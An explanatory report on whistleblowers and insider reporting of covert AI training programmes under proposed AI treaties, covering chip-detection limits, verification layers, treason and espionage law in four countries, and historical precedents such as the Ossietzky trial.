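# Reporting a Secret AI Programme in Wartime: Whistleblowers, Defectors and Treason Law

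## What is insider reporting, and why would an AI treaty need it?

Insider reporting is the disclosure of a secret activity by someone who knows about it through their work. Insiders can be scientists, but also the builders who pour the concrete, the suppliers who deliver the transformers and the officials who sign the budget. Several groups of researchers have drafted treaties to limit advanced AI, and many of the drafts rely on insiders to expose covert AI programmes. A covert programme is AI development or computing capacity that a state hides because the treaty forbids it or requires the state to declare it. War makes insider reporting much harder, because a state at war is likely to treat an insider who talks as a spy or a traitor.

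A hypothetical engineer maintains cooling equipment in a country at war. Before the war, her government joined a treaty that bans training AI models above a certain size (training is the long computation that produces a model). Her employer sends her to a building marked on maps as a refrigerated warehouse. Inside she finds several thousand AI chips, and a colleague tells her that the chips are training a model well over the limit for the army. The government has declared neither the building nor the chips. If she reports this, the right term for her act depends on why she does it, whom she tells and how much she hands over.

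| Label | Usual motive | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower: deliberately reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it | To stop the violation | The treaty's inspectors, or an authority at home | The address, a chip count, little else |
| Leaker to the press | To inform the public or embarrass the government | A journalist, and then everybody | Whatever she and the editor choose to print |
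| Defector: leaves for another state and tells it what she knows | Safety, disillusion, a new life | The host government | Everything, over weeks of questioning |
| Recruited spy | Money, conviction or blackmail | A foreign intelligence officer who directs her | What the officer asks for, much of it unrelated to the treaty |
| Interviewed employee | None; she answers because she has to | Inspectors on a visit | Answers, perhaps false ones, with slips in them |

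The same conduct can fit several of these labels. Suppose she emails the inspectors in March, crosses the border in April and spends the summer telling her hosts all she knows in return for a flat and a pension. She has blown the whistle and defected, and a prosecutor at home would also accuse her of spying. Going to a newspaper instead would be no safer, because the enemy could read what it published.

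It also matters who the inspectors are. Verification is how treaty members judge whether the others comply. The verifier is the state or international body that checks compliance, and the inspected state is the one it checks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) leave open whether the verifier should be a neutral third party or the rival government itself. They write that an inspected state would more easily trust a third party to act in good faith, but that a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. If the members choose the rival government, the engineer's treaty report would go to the same government as a spy's report.

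### What the proposed treaties would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring. The ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much computation to train.

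To make the cap checkable, the draft bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, used here as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because such methods would let a cheat do more with the same chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four specify a limit on training, ranging from 10^24, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, to 10^27, a thousand times higher. Five of the eight include protections for whistleblowers.

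As of early December 2026, no binding treaty limits frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit AI training. The United States and China have an understanding about military use. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work. The reported terms leave both countries free to train whatever models they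 like.

The US and Chinese presidents' September summit in Washington produced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, saw no major breakthroughs in the summit. The White House said the dialogue was meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly the same words from the Chinese side. Disputes over AI chips were still continuing when the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

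The United Nations has not got further. Singapore has proposed a framework convention on AI safety, but its foreign minister thinks it is too late to ask for a pause, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Such a resolution would not bind anyone to limits. Talks on autonomous weapons ended the same month with a plan for more talks and no firm commitment, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In September, Koh and Walton (2026) were still calling for urgent legal efforts in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*. Any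 account of how insiders would serve an AI treaty must therefore rely on proposed designs and analogies with older weapons.

### Why hidden chips are hard to find

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the enforcement of a treaty on chips into three tasks. Inspectors must prevent violations on monitored chips, keep new chips from reaching unmonitored hands, and find chips that are already hidden. Cutting the power to the building is a crude fallback for monitored chips. For new chips, treaty members could watch or halt the factories, because the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. No such fallback exists for chips in an unknown building. They argue that as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips becomes intractable before the other two tasks do, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings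 and there are more ordinary buildings to search.

Paper records can show who owns most frontier AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the company that owns them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder and leave something like a million chips unaccounted for, which puts a very rough ceiling on the size of any hidden cluster. But knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, though it searched only for large sites.

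Koopmanschap and Barten judge satellite images reliable for finding data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which caught every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Large sites are easier to spot because of their cooling equipment. Ten thousand chips need an array of cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look unusual next to a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

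These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state conceals its sites, no one can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

How much the gap matters depends on where the treaty sets its cap, and some rough arithmetic shows by how much. An H100 manages about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job might get 40% of that. The time a site needs is then

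time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14).

A site with 1,000 chips, too small for satellites to pick out, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, enough to break the cap in the Scher draft every month. At a cap of 10^27, even 10,000 chips would need about eight years, so a government in a hurry would want 100,000 chips, which would take nine or ten months. Satellites could therefore detect most sites capable of breaking the looser treaties' caps, at least if the state hides them badly. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to force the caps down over time, so satellites may become less useful.

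They acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The case for insiders is even stronger for forbidden research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, an amount Scher calls effectively undetectable.

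Inspections do not close the gap by themselves, because inspectors first need to know where to look. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, requested by another member or ordered by the verifier. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows one at any facility in any member state, and the state cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever requested one. The engineer's email would give inspectors the address they need. Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify research restrictions lists whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects, in an order based on an informal weighing of benefits and drawbacks.

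### Three ways to learn from people

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and a determined state could probably evade these until engineers have done much more work. The other three rely on personnel, because it is hard for a large group of people to keep a secret. These layers need little new technology and could start at short notice.

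In a whistleblower programme, the inspected state lets employees report violations privately and within narrow limits. Employees could see in confidence what their employer had told the verifier, so they could recognise a false declaration. They would also regularly meet the verifier's staff in person, which would make it harder for the state to suppress a report. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes simple, well precedented and ready to implement. But they cannot say how well one would work, because that depends on how many accomplices the violation needs and how loyal they are.

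In interviews, by contrast, an employee can give the secret away without meaning to, for example when two colleagues' accounts do not match. Interviews are also simple and have precedents, such as the right of inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention to interview staff. However, an accomplice who lies well can defeat them. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

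National intelligence covers human sources, intercepted communications and hacking. Unlike the other two methods, it can succeed without the inspected state's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. The drawbacks, according to Baker and colleagues, are that national intelligence is more adversarial, its claims are harder for third parties to check, and its effectiveness is again unclear.

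A state can counter all three methods by confining the violation to a small, well-vetted and closely watched group, and by compartmentalising the work so that each person knows only what their own task requires. A cooling engineer, for example, might never learn what the chips were doing. These measures reduce the number of insiders who understand the secret, and perhaps also the leak rate, which is the chance that one insider reveals it in one year. The small sites that satellites miss also have fewer staff, and so fewer potential whistleblowers. Automation would reduce the number of insiders further. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, though Baker and colleagues think that leaders, construction crews and maintenance staff would remain.

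Hiding a programme, however, brings in more people who could report it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. The state has to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and the company's employees become potential informants. Splitting a training run across many small sites also tends to bring in more accomplices.

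### What a war removes

In peacetime, insider reporting under a treaty relies heavily on the inspected state's consent. Baker and colleagues write that verifiers could run a whistleblower programme without it, but would lose practices that matter to its success, such as regular interviews with employees. A government at war has reasons to withdraw that consent, since a data centre is a plausible missile target and an inspector who has visited one could tell the enemy where to aim. Once the inspectors leave, the interviews stop and a tip can no longer lead to a site visit.

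War also restricts travel. An engineer who might have spoken to the verifier at a conference abroad now needs an exit permit, and requesting one attracts attention. She has less reason to trust a foreign body to keep her name secret, and other governments have more reason to suspect that a dramatic report from a country at war is propaganda or bait.

How much a war disrupts inspections and insider reporting depends on who is fighting whom. If the inspected state is at war with a country outside the treaty, it may still tolerate inspectors from neutral members. If it is at war with the verifier's government, it almost certainly will not, and it is also likely to withdraw the legal tolerance that a whistleblower programme needs. Even a narrow report that the state had promised to permit can then look like help to the enemy, whatever the engineer intended. Her safety then depends less on the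 state's promises than on plausible deniability, which means she can deny having reported because there are other likely explanations for what the state observes.

War disrupts national intelligence least, because it never needed permission from the country being monitored. This is bad for the engineer, because the recipient she can most likely still reach may be the enemy's intelligence service.

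## When does the law treat such a report as treason or espionage?

The engineer's email to the inspectors contains an address and a chip count. In many countries that would be enough for a criminal charge, even in peacetime. A prosecutor could choose from three kinds of offence, which differ mainly in who must receive the information and what the engineer must intend.

Treason is a breach of allegiance. In its older, narrow form, the prosecutor has to prove that the accused owed loyalty to the state, that the state had an enemy, and that the accused took the enemy's side and gave it real help. Espionage, which does not require an enemy, usually consists of gathering or passing on defence information for a foreign recipient, when the accused knew or should have known that this could harm her own state. For unauthorised disclosure, the prosecutor has to show that the information was protected,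 that the accused had it through her work, and that she gave it to someone, foreign or not, who had no right to it.

The engineer's country is imaginary, but the law of four real ones gives an idea of what she would face.

| Country | Offence | Who must receive the information or benefit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Disclosure of defence information, section 793(d) | Anyone not entitled to it | 10 years |
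| United States | Espionage, section 794(a) | A foreign government, force or citizen | Death, in listed cases |
| United States | Wartime espionage, section 794(b) | The enemy | Death |
| United States | Treason | An enemy | Death |
| China | Leaking state secrets, article 398 | Anyone not entitled to them | 7 years |
| China | Supplying secrets or intelligence abroad, article 111 | Any body or person outside the country | Death, in the gravest cases |
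| Russia | Disclosure of state secrets, article 283 | Anyone not entitled to them | 7 years |
| Russia | Confidential cooperation, article 275.1 | A foreign state, or an international or foreign organisation | 8 years |
| Russia | Treason, article 275 | The same, or an enemy | Life |
| United Kingdom | Official Secrets Act 1989 | Anyone, without lawful authority | 2 years |
| United Kingdom | National Security Act 2023, section 1 | A foreign power | Life |
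| United Kingdom | Treason | The King's enemies | Life |

### United States

The US Constitution confines treason to making war on the United States or "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort". A conviction requires a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same act. An enemy here means a power in open hostilities with the country. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while it was an American ally, and prosecutors charged them with conspiracy to commit espionage instead. The Supreme Court held in *Cramer v. United States* (1945) that helping an enemy is not treason without an intent to betray. An engineer who writes to a neutral inspectorate to stop a violation probably lacks that intent, even if the enemy benefits.

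The Espionage Act of 1917 applies much more broadly. Its main offence, section 794 of the U.S. Code (*Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government*), covers information passed to a foreign government, a foreign party or armed force, or any "subject, or citizen thereof". The list doesn't include international organisations, but this would probably not protect the engineer, because the inspector who opens her email is a citizen of some country.

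The prosecutor would also have to prove that she intended, or had reason to believe, that the information would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941) the Supreme Court refused to distinguish between friendly and hostile nations. The treaty's other members gain from learning of a violation, which is why it has inspectors. Her lawyer could answer that a working treaty also benefits the United States. But under the statute, advantage to a foreign nation is enough, so this argument might not help her much.

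She could be guilty before she sends anything. Section 793, in the U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship*, makes it a crime to enter a defence site, or otherwise obtain information about it, with the same intent or reason to believe. These sites include factories and laboratories where private firms work under government contract, so walking along the racks to count chips for the inspectors could be an offence. A friend who hides her afterwards, with reason to suspect what she did, risks ten years in prison under section 792.

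The programme's illegality is not a defence to these charges. President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbade officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, but the Espionage Act protects information "relating to the national defense", whatever its classification. The Act also covers disclosures made from public-spirited motives. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a naval analyst who had sent satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard to a defence magazine. The court rejected his argument that Congress had aimed the Act only at real spies.

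In wartime, section 794(b) also applies. It covers almost any information about defence that might be useful to the enemy, if the accused intends the enemy to have it. A jury can consider death for this offence without the special findings that 794(a) requires. Under 794(a), the jury must find either that the leak led to the death of an American agent, or that it directly concerned certain secrets, such as nuclear weapons, war plans or another "major weapons system or major element of defense strategy". A prosecutor could argue that a large military AI model fits that last phrase. If the argument succeeded, the death penalty would be available in peacetime too.

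The choice of verifier affects how prosecutors can prove intent. The engineer's email is itself the proof if she sends it to the enemy government, but if she writes to a neutral body, prosecutors have to show that she meant the information to be passed to the enemy. The meaning of "time of war" is less clear. Congress last declared a war in 1942, and in 1970 the highest US military court ruled that the same phrase in a military statute required a declaration. In an undeclared war, prosecutors might have to use 794(a) instead.

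### China

Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence to an organ, organisation or individual outside the country. This covers an inspectorate in Geneva or Vienna, whether or not it counts as a foreign power. The Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence" broadly in 2001, as matters that bear on national security and interests and that the state has not made public, or should not make public under its rules. The address of the warehouse would qualify even if nobody had marked it secret.

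The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, extends the definition of espionage to supplying any documents, data, materials or items related to national security and interests. A foreign recipient need not be a spy agency. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, also requires offices to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would do some harm if released. It still restricts foreign travel by staff with access to secrets, including for a period after they leave the job.

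The word "unlawfully" in article 111 gives the engineer one possible defence. If China had ratified a treaty that entitled her to report, her lawyer could argue that the report was lawful. Chinese procedure would make this defence harder to present. Secrecy officials in the executive certify whether disputed material is a state secret. Courts hear state-secrets cases behind closed doors, and during a national-security investigation her lawyer needs the investigators' permission to see her.

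Most of these penalties apply in both war and peace. In war, article 110, the espionage article, also punishes pointing out bombing or shelling targets to the enemy. A useful treaty report has to give the site's location, so a report that reaches an enemy contains the information this offence covers.

### Russia

Russian law is the most explicit about international bodies. *Условия наступления уголовной ответственности за государственную измену*, an explainer on a local government's website, lists four forms of treason under article 275, including handing state secrets to a foreign state or to an "international or foreign organisation". The offence does not require an enemy, so a report to the treaty's inspectors could be treason even in peacetime.

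Article 275.1, added in July 2022, can apply even if no secret is disclosed. It criminalises "confidential cooperation" with a foreign state or an international or foreign organisation. The cooperation must aim to help activities "knowingly directed against the security" of Russia, as quoted in Newdosh's *A Dagestani resident will be tried under the article on "confidential cooperation with foreigners"*. Using a confidential reporting channel is almost by definition confidential cooperation, so the engineer would have to persuade a court during the war that an inspection was not directed against Russia's security.

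Investigators do not need a real recipient either. Pavel Pishchulin, a former prison employee and the first person charged under the article, received five years for corresponding with an agent of the FSB, Russia's security service, who was posing as Ukrainian. Mediazona's *Russia’s “treason‑lite” law* (2025) counted more than 100 cases since then, at least some of them built on similar stings.

Russia also has the best illegality defence of the four countries on paper, but the engineer would almost certainly lose if she relied on it. Article 7 of Russia's 1993 Law on State Secrets forbids officials to classify information about violations of the law by state bodies, so she could argue that a data centre built in breach of a ratified treaty was never a valid secret. The lawyer Ivan Pavlov dates the last known acquittal in a treason case to 1999, according to *Treason*, a country report from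 the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). That year a St Petersburg court acquitted Alexander Nikitin, a former naval officer who had written about nuclear waste from submarines for a Norwegian environmental group. Meduza's *A grim new record* (2025) found no acquittals for treason or espionage in 2025.

The war in Ukraine has changed Russia's treason law and sped up its trials. In July 2022 Russia added "siding with an enemy" to the definition of treason, and in April 2023 it raised the maximum penalty from 20 years to life. Between February 2022 and December 2024 the average treason or espionage trial took less than two months, down from more than six before the war. Military courts issued 230 of the 536 convictions in that period, usually without naming the defendants. Convictions have kept rising since. The legal-rights group Department One counted 468 people convicted in 2025 on charges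 of this kind, including IT workers, according to The Insider. Its count for the first half of 2026 was 284, according to Memorial's *Number of ‘high treason’ and ‘espionage’ cases this year exceeds total* (2026). The total for 1997 to 2021 was 170, according to RFE/RL's *Правозащитники вновь зафиксировали резкий рост числа дел о госизмене* (2026).

Few of these people resemble the engineer. In 59% of the treason cases up to the end of 2024, the charge was siding with an enemy, which typically meant trying to join the Ukrainian army or setting fire to a recruitment office. The figures therefore cannot be used to predict how a court would treat a report to treaty inspectors. The cases do suggest that even slight help to the other side can count as treason, since one man received 13 years for giving 50 euros to the Ukrainian military.

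Russia could also leave the treaty once a war began. Article 284.3 of its Criminal Code punishes people who help carry out decisions of international organisations to which Russia does not belong, and after a withdrawal it could cover anyone who helped the inspectors. It is one of 12 articles that Russia added to the code between 2022 and 2025, according to Memorial's *Enemies not criminals* (2026), though the group's database contains no prosecutions under it. The engineer's colleagues may also come under pressure, because the legal scholars Антонов and Черепанов (2026) propose a legal duty on citizens to report treason, espionage and confidential cooperation. An insider cannot rely on the law as it stood in peacetime, because a state can rewrite it within weeks of a war starting. Iran widened its spying laws after its 2025 war with Israel.

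### United Kingdom

British law treats a report to a neutral inspectorate very differently from one to a rival government. Section 1 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to disclose protected information for a purpose that the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, is prejudicial to the country's safety or interests. The disclosure must also be linked to a foreign power. The Act's list of foreign powers covers foreign governments, their agencies and similar authorities, and governing parties. It omits international organisations and, unlike the American list, ordinary foreign citizens.

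An engineer who wrote to an independent treaty body could therefore credibly argue that section 1 did not apply to her. The argument would fail if the prosecutor proved that she was working with a foreign government or meant to benefit one. If the treaty made a rival government the verifier, as Baker and colleagues think possible, she could not make this argument.

She would still be liable under the Official Secrets Act 1989, though the maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act applies to government contractors as well as officials, and it would probably cover her because her firm works for the army. She would commit an offence if she made a "damaging" disclosure about defence to anyone without lawful authority, and a disclosure counts as damaging if it is likely to harm the armed forces' capability.

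British courts have twice ruled out the defence that the state was in the wrong. In *Chandler v DPP* (1962), anti-nuclear protesters who had planned to block an air base wanted to argue that disarmament was in the country's interests. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the disposition of the armed forces was a matter for the government and that a jury could not question its judgment. The case concerned an older secrets law, but the 2023 Act has similar wording on safety and interests.

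In *R v Shayler* (2002), David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5 who had given documents to a newspaper, wanted to argue that they exposed wrongdoing. The Lords ruled that the 1989 Act contained no public-interest defence to the charges. They found this compatible with freedom of expression because Shayler could have taken the concerns to senior officials, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. A jury later convicted Shayler, who was sentenced to six months in prison. The section that would apply to the engineer has no public-interest defence either.

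In wartime, the Treason Act of 1351, which is still in force, also applies to those who adhere to the King's enemies. War otherwise affects the evidence more than the offences, since a prosecutor will find it much easier to show damage or prejudice during fighting.

### Where whistleblower law stops

Whistleblower laws mostly protect a person's job, and only when the disclosure was legal. Britain's, for example, does not protect workers who commit an offence by making the disclosure. If secrecy law makes the report a crime, the engineer cannot use employment law to make it lawful.

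The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and public procurement. It leaves national security to the member states and does not override their laws on classified information. A report about a secret army data centre would probably fall outside the directive for both reasons. The EU's AI Act extends the directive's protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but it does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

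A 1998 statute gives American intelligence employees and contractors a route for classified complaints. They take an "urgent concern" to their agency's inspector general, who investigates misconduct there and has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees of Congress. An employee who wants to approach the committees directly must first tell the head of the agency and follow instructions on how to do so securely. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine for several weeks, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. The complaint reached Congress after a public row.

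Laws written for AI companies have other limits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The threshold is high, at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it probably wouldn't cover the engineer, who looks after the chillers.

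The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect more people, including contractors and former staff. It would cover reports of breaches of federal law and of any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security that an employer has failed to deal with. An employer who retaliated would have to reinstate the worker and pay double the lost wages. Sayidali and colleagues consider the danger standard the bill's defining feature, because many of the worst AI risks are not yet illegal.

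Under a treaty with a training cap, that feature would matter less, since domestic law would presumably ban the training run anyway. The engineer's difficulty is the recipient, because the bill protects only a "lawful act" of informing her employer, regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general or Congress. It does not mention international bodies, and it would not stop a prosecution for espionage. It also encourages employees to report weak security that might let a foreign entity steal advanced AI, and a wartime government could easily describe the engineer's own email as a leak of that kind.

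In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither version when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in late August. A separate bill, which the Senate passed in May (Congressional Record, 2026), would protect defence contractors' employees from retaliation ordered by a federal official, not just by their employer. This bill is closer to the engineer's situation, but it too concerns reprisals at work.

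### When the authorised channel leads to the violator

Nearly all these channels lead to the whistleblower's own government. They work well enough when a company has broken the law or an agency has acted without the president's knowledge, because someone higher up may want to know, but they fail when the leadership ordered the violation. If the cabinet approved the warehouse, the engineer's inspector general answers to an official who already knows about it, and her complaint mainly reveals that she objects. The only recipients with a clear interest in acting are then abroad, and espionage laws apply to reports made to them.

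The reasoning in *Shayler* is also weaker when a country's leaders ordered the treaty violation. The Lords accepted a ban on public disclosure because they thought the internal routes were real alternatives, but in this case most of those routes lead to people who serve those leaders. A court could still review a refusal of permission to disclose. However, British judges rarely overrule ministers on defence, and they would be least willing to do so in wartime.

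An inspected state can intimidate potential whistleblowers, secure their loyalty or control what they learn, according to the summary of one verification study in AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025). The summary concludes that this limits the usefulness of whistleblower programmes in national security. Legislatures are a partial exception, because opposition members have their own reasons to expose a government. But they are also citizens of the state at war, and secrecy law may restrict what they can do with a report.

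People who expose other secret weapons programmes face the same legal risk. The German editor Carl von Ossietzky, the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov and the Israeli technician Mordechai Vanunu each faced charges for revealing secrets after they exposed their governments' weapons work. A treaty could oblige its members to exempt reports to inspectors from their secrecy laws, but until they change those laws, an engineer who makes such a report still risks prosecution.

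### Public-interest defences and the case against them

Canada's secrecy statute, now called the Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act, binds intelligence staff and some other officials to secrecy for life, but it gives them a public-interest defence if they are charged with revealing operational secrets. The official must have acted to reveal a crime under Canadian law that someone was committing in the course of government duties, and the benefit of disclosure must outweigh the harm. The court considers, among other things, whether the official revealed more than necessary and how serious the crime was. Unless someone's life or physical safety was at stake, the official must also have gone first to the head of the department or the deputy attorney general, and then to an independent review agency, and given each a reasonable time to respond.

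The Canadian defence has two major gaps for a treaty report. It applies only to crimes under an Act of Parliament, so Canada would first have to make the forbidden training run a crime. It also does not cover the offences of giving secrets to a "foreign entity", which carry life imprisonment. The statute defines that term to include an "association of foreign powers", and a prosecutor could argue that this includes a treaty organisation.

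The Tshwane Principles go further. Twenty-two organisations consulted more than 500 experts and published the principles in June 2013 as non-binding guidance on how states should balance secrecy against the right to information. Under the principles, an official may report wrongdoing internally or to an independent oversight body, whatever the official's motive. The official may also go public if those routes have failed or would be useless or dangerous, provided that the official reveals no more than necessary and reasonably believes the benefit outweighs the harm. For disclosures outside these rules, the official should still be able to raise a public-interest defence in court.

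The principles also limit what a state may keep secret. They treat a state's possession of nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction as a matter of overriding public interest, but allow secrecy about how the weapons are made and how well they work. A similar rule would suit an AI treaty quite well. People could report the existence and size of a forbidden data centre, while the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its military uses would stay secret. But people disagree far more about whether a large AI model belongs in the same category as these weapons than about whether a nuclear warhead does.

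European human-rights law already does a version of this balancing. In *Bucur and Toma v Romania* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated an intelligence employee's right to free expression by convicting him for revealing illegal phone-tapping. The judges weighed the public interest in the disclosure, the harm it caused, the employee's good faith and the lack of a working internal channel. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner to receive complaints. The National Security Act 2023 included neither.

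Governments have serious reasons to resist a public-interest defence. The judges in *Shayler* stressed that an insider knows only some of the facts, so a detail that looks harmless may give the enemy information it was missing. The disclosure does its harm at once, while a court weighs that harm months or years later. A trial can add to the damage, because the government may have to reveal more secrets to prove how harmful the first disclosure was. A real spy could also prepare the defence by mixing some evidence of wrongdoing into the stolen files.

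These objections are strong when someone hands a newspaper thousands of documents, but weaker when someone sends a short report to a neutral inspectorate bound to secrecy, because the state has already agreed by treaty that the inspectors may know about such sites. The difference is smaller in wartime, because the engineer's two lines still contain the location of a military target, and she cannot be sure who will read them after the inspectors do. To answer the security case, a defence would probably have to cover only reports with minimal content, sent to a recipient that the state had accepted in advance and was not at war with. None of the four countries in the table has enacted such a defence.

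## What happened to people who exposed their own state's weapons programmes?

Germany between the world wars is the closest precedent for the engineer's case, because its courts convicted people of treason for reporting breaches of an arms treaty. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned an air force. The army evaded both rules, sometimes with the cabinet's knowledge and sometimes without it, and pacifist journalists reported what they found. Vil Mirzayanov in Russia and Mordechai Vanunu in Israel later revealed far more dangerous weapons, and their governments treated them very differently.

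### Weimar Germany

Prosecutors used two laws that the republic had inherited from the empire. A treason clause forbade publishing news that had to be kept secret from other governments for the "good of the Reich", and the Espionage Act of 1914 protected military secrets.

| Defendants | Trial | What they had reported | Sentence and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felix Fechenbach | 1922 | Paramilitary organisations | Five years on this charge; Bavaria later pardoned him |
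| Walter Oehme | 1923 | Army recruitment, and a secret meeting about a border militia | One year |
| Friedrich Küster and Berthold Jacob | 1928 | Temporary volunteers who took the army over its limit | Nine months; an amnesty spared them both |
| Carl von Ossietzky and Walter Kreiser | 1931 | Two disguised air units | 18 months; Ossietzky served under eight, Kreiser fled |

On 12 March 1929 Ossietzky, editor of the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne*, published an article on aviation by Kreiser, an aircraft designer writing under a pseudonym. According to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (1992), Kreiser disclosed that a coastal flying section of the airline Lufthansa was really a branch of the navy. He also disclosed that an army test unit called Department M had moved across a Berlin airfield and changed its name, so that the defence minister would not have to explain to a member of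 parliament that M also stood for "military". He wrote that each unit had thirty to forty aircraft, not all of which were always in Germany. The army was in fact running a secret flying school in the Soviet Union.

The supreme court in Leipzig heard the case behind closed doors in November 1931 and rejected all 19 defence witnesses. An army expert swore that both units were disguised military units. His testimony helped convict Kreiser and Ossietzky, and it confirmed that Germany was breaking the treaty. Kreiser escaped to France and published accounts of the secret trial there. Ossietzky stayed in Germany, went to prison in May 1932 and was released under an amnesty that December. The Nazis arrested him two months later. He won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938 from the effects of his imprisonment.

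The judges based much of their reasoning on loyalty. They held that nobody had a right to denounce breaches of international law in public, and that a citizen who wanted the law upheld could only turn to the competent domestic authorities. In the earlier Oehme case, the court had written that "every citizen must remain loyal to his own country", and that the treaty bound states but not individuals. German law did not protect Ossietzky either, although it banned what he had exposed. His daughter's lawyers later pointed out that a 1926 regulation had made building military aircraft a crime. The maximum penalty was three months in prison, a sixth of Ossietzky's sentence.

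Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, shows how closely treason prosecutions followed Germany's foreign relations. In April 1922 the chief prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, thought that revealing a hidden arms dump was treason only if the report implied that the authorities favoured or tolerated it. He argued that prosecuting such reports did more damage than the reports themselves, because it suggested that the government had something to hide.

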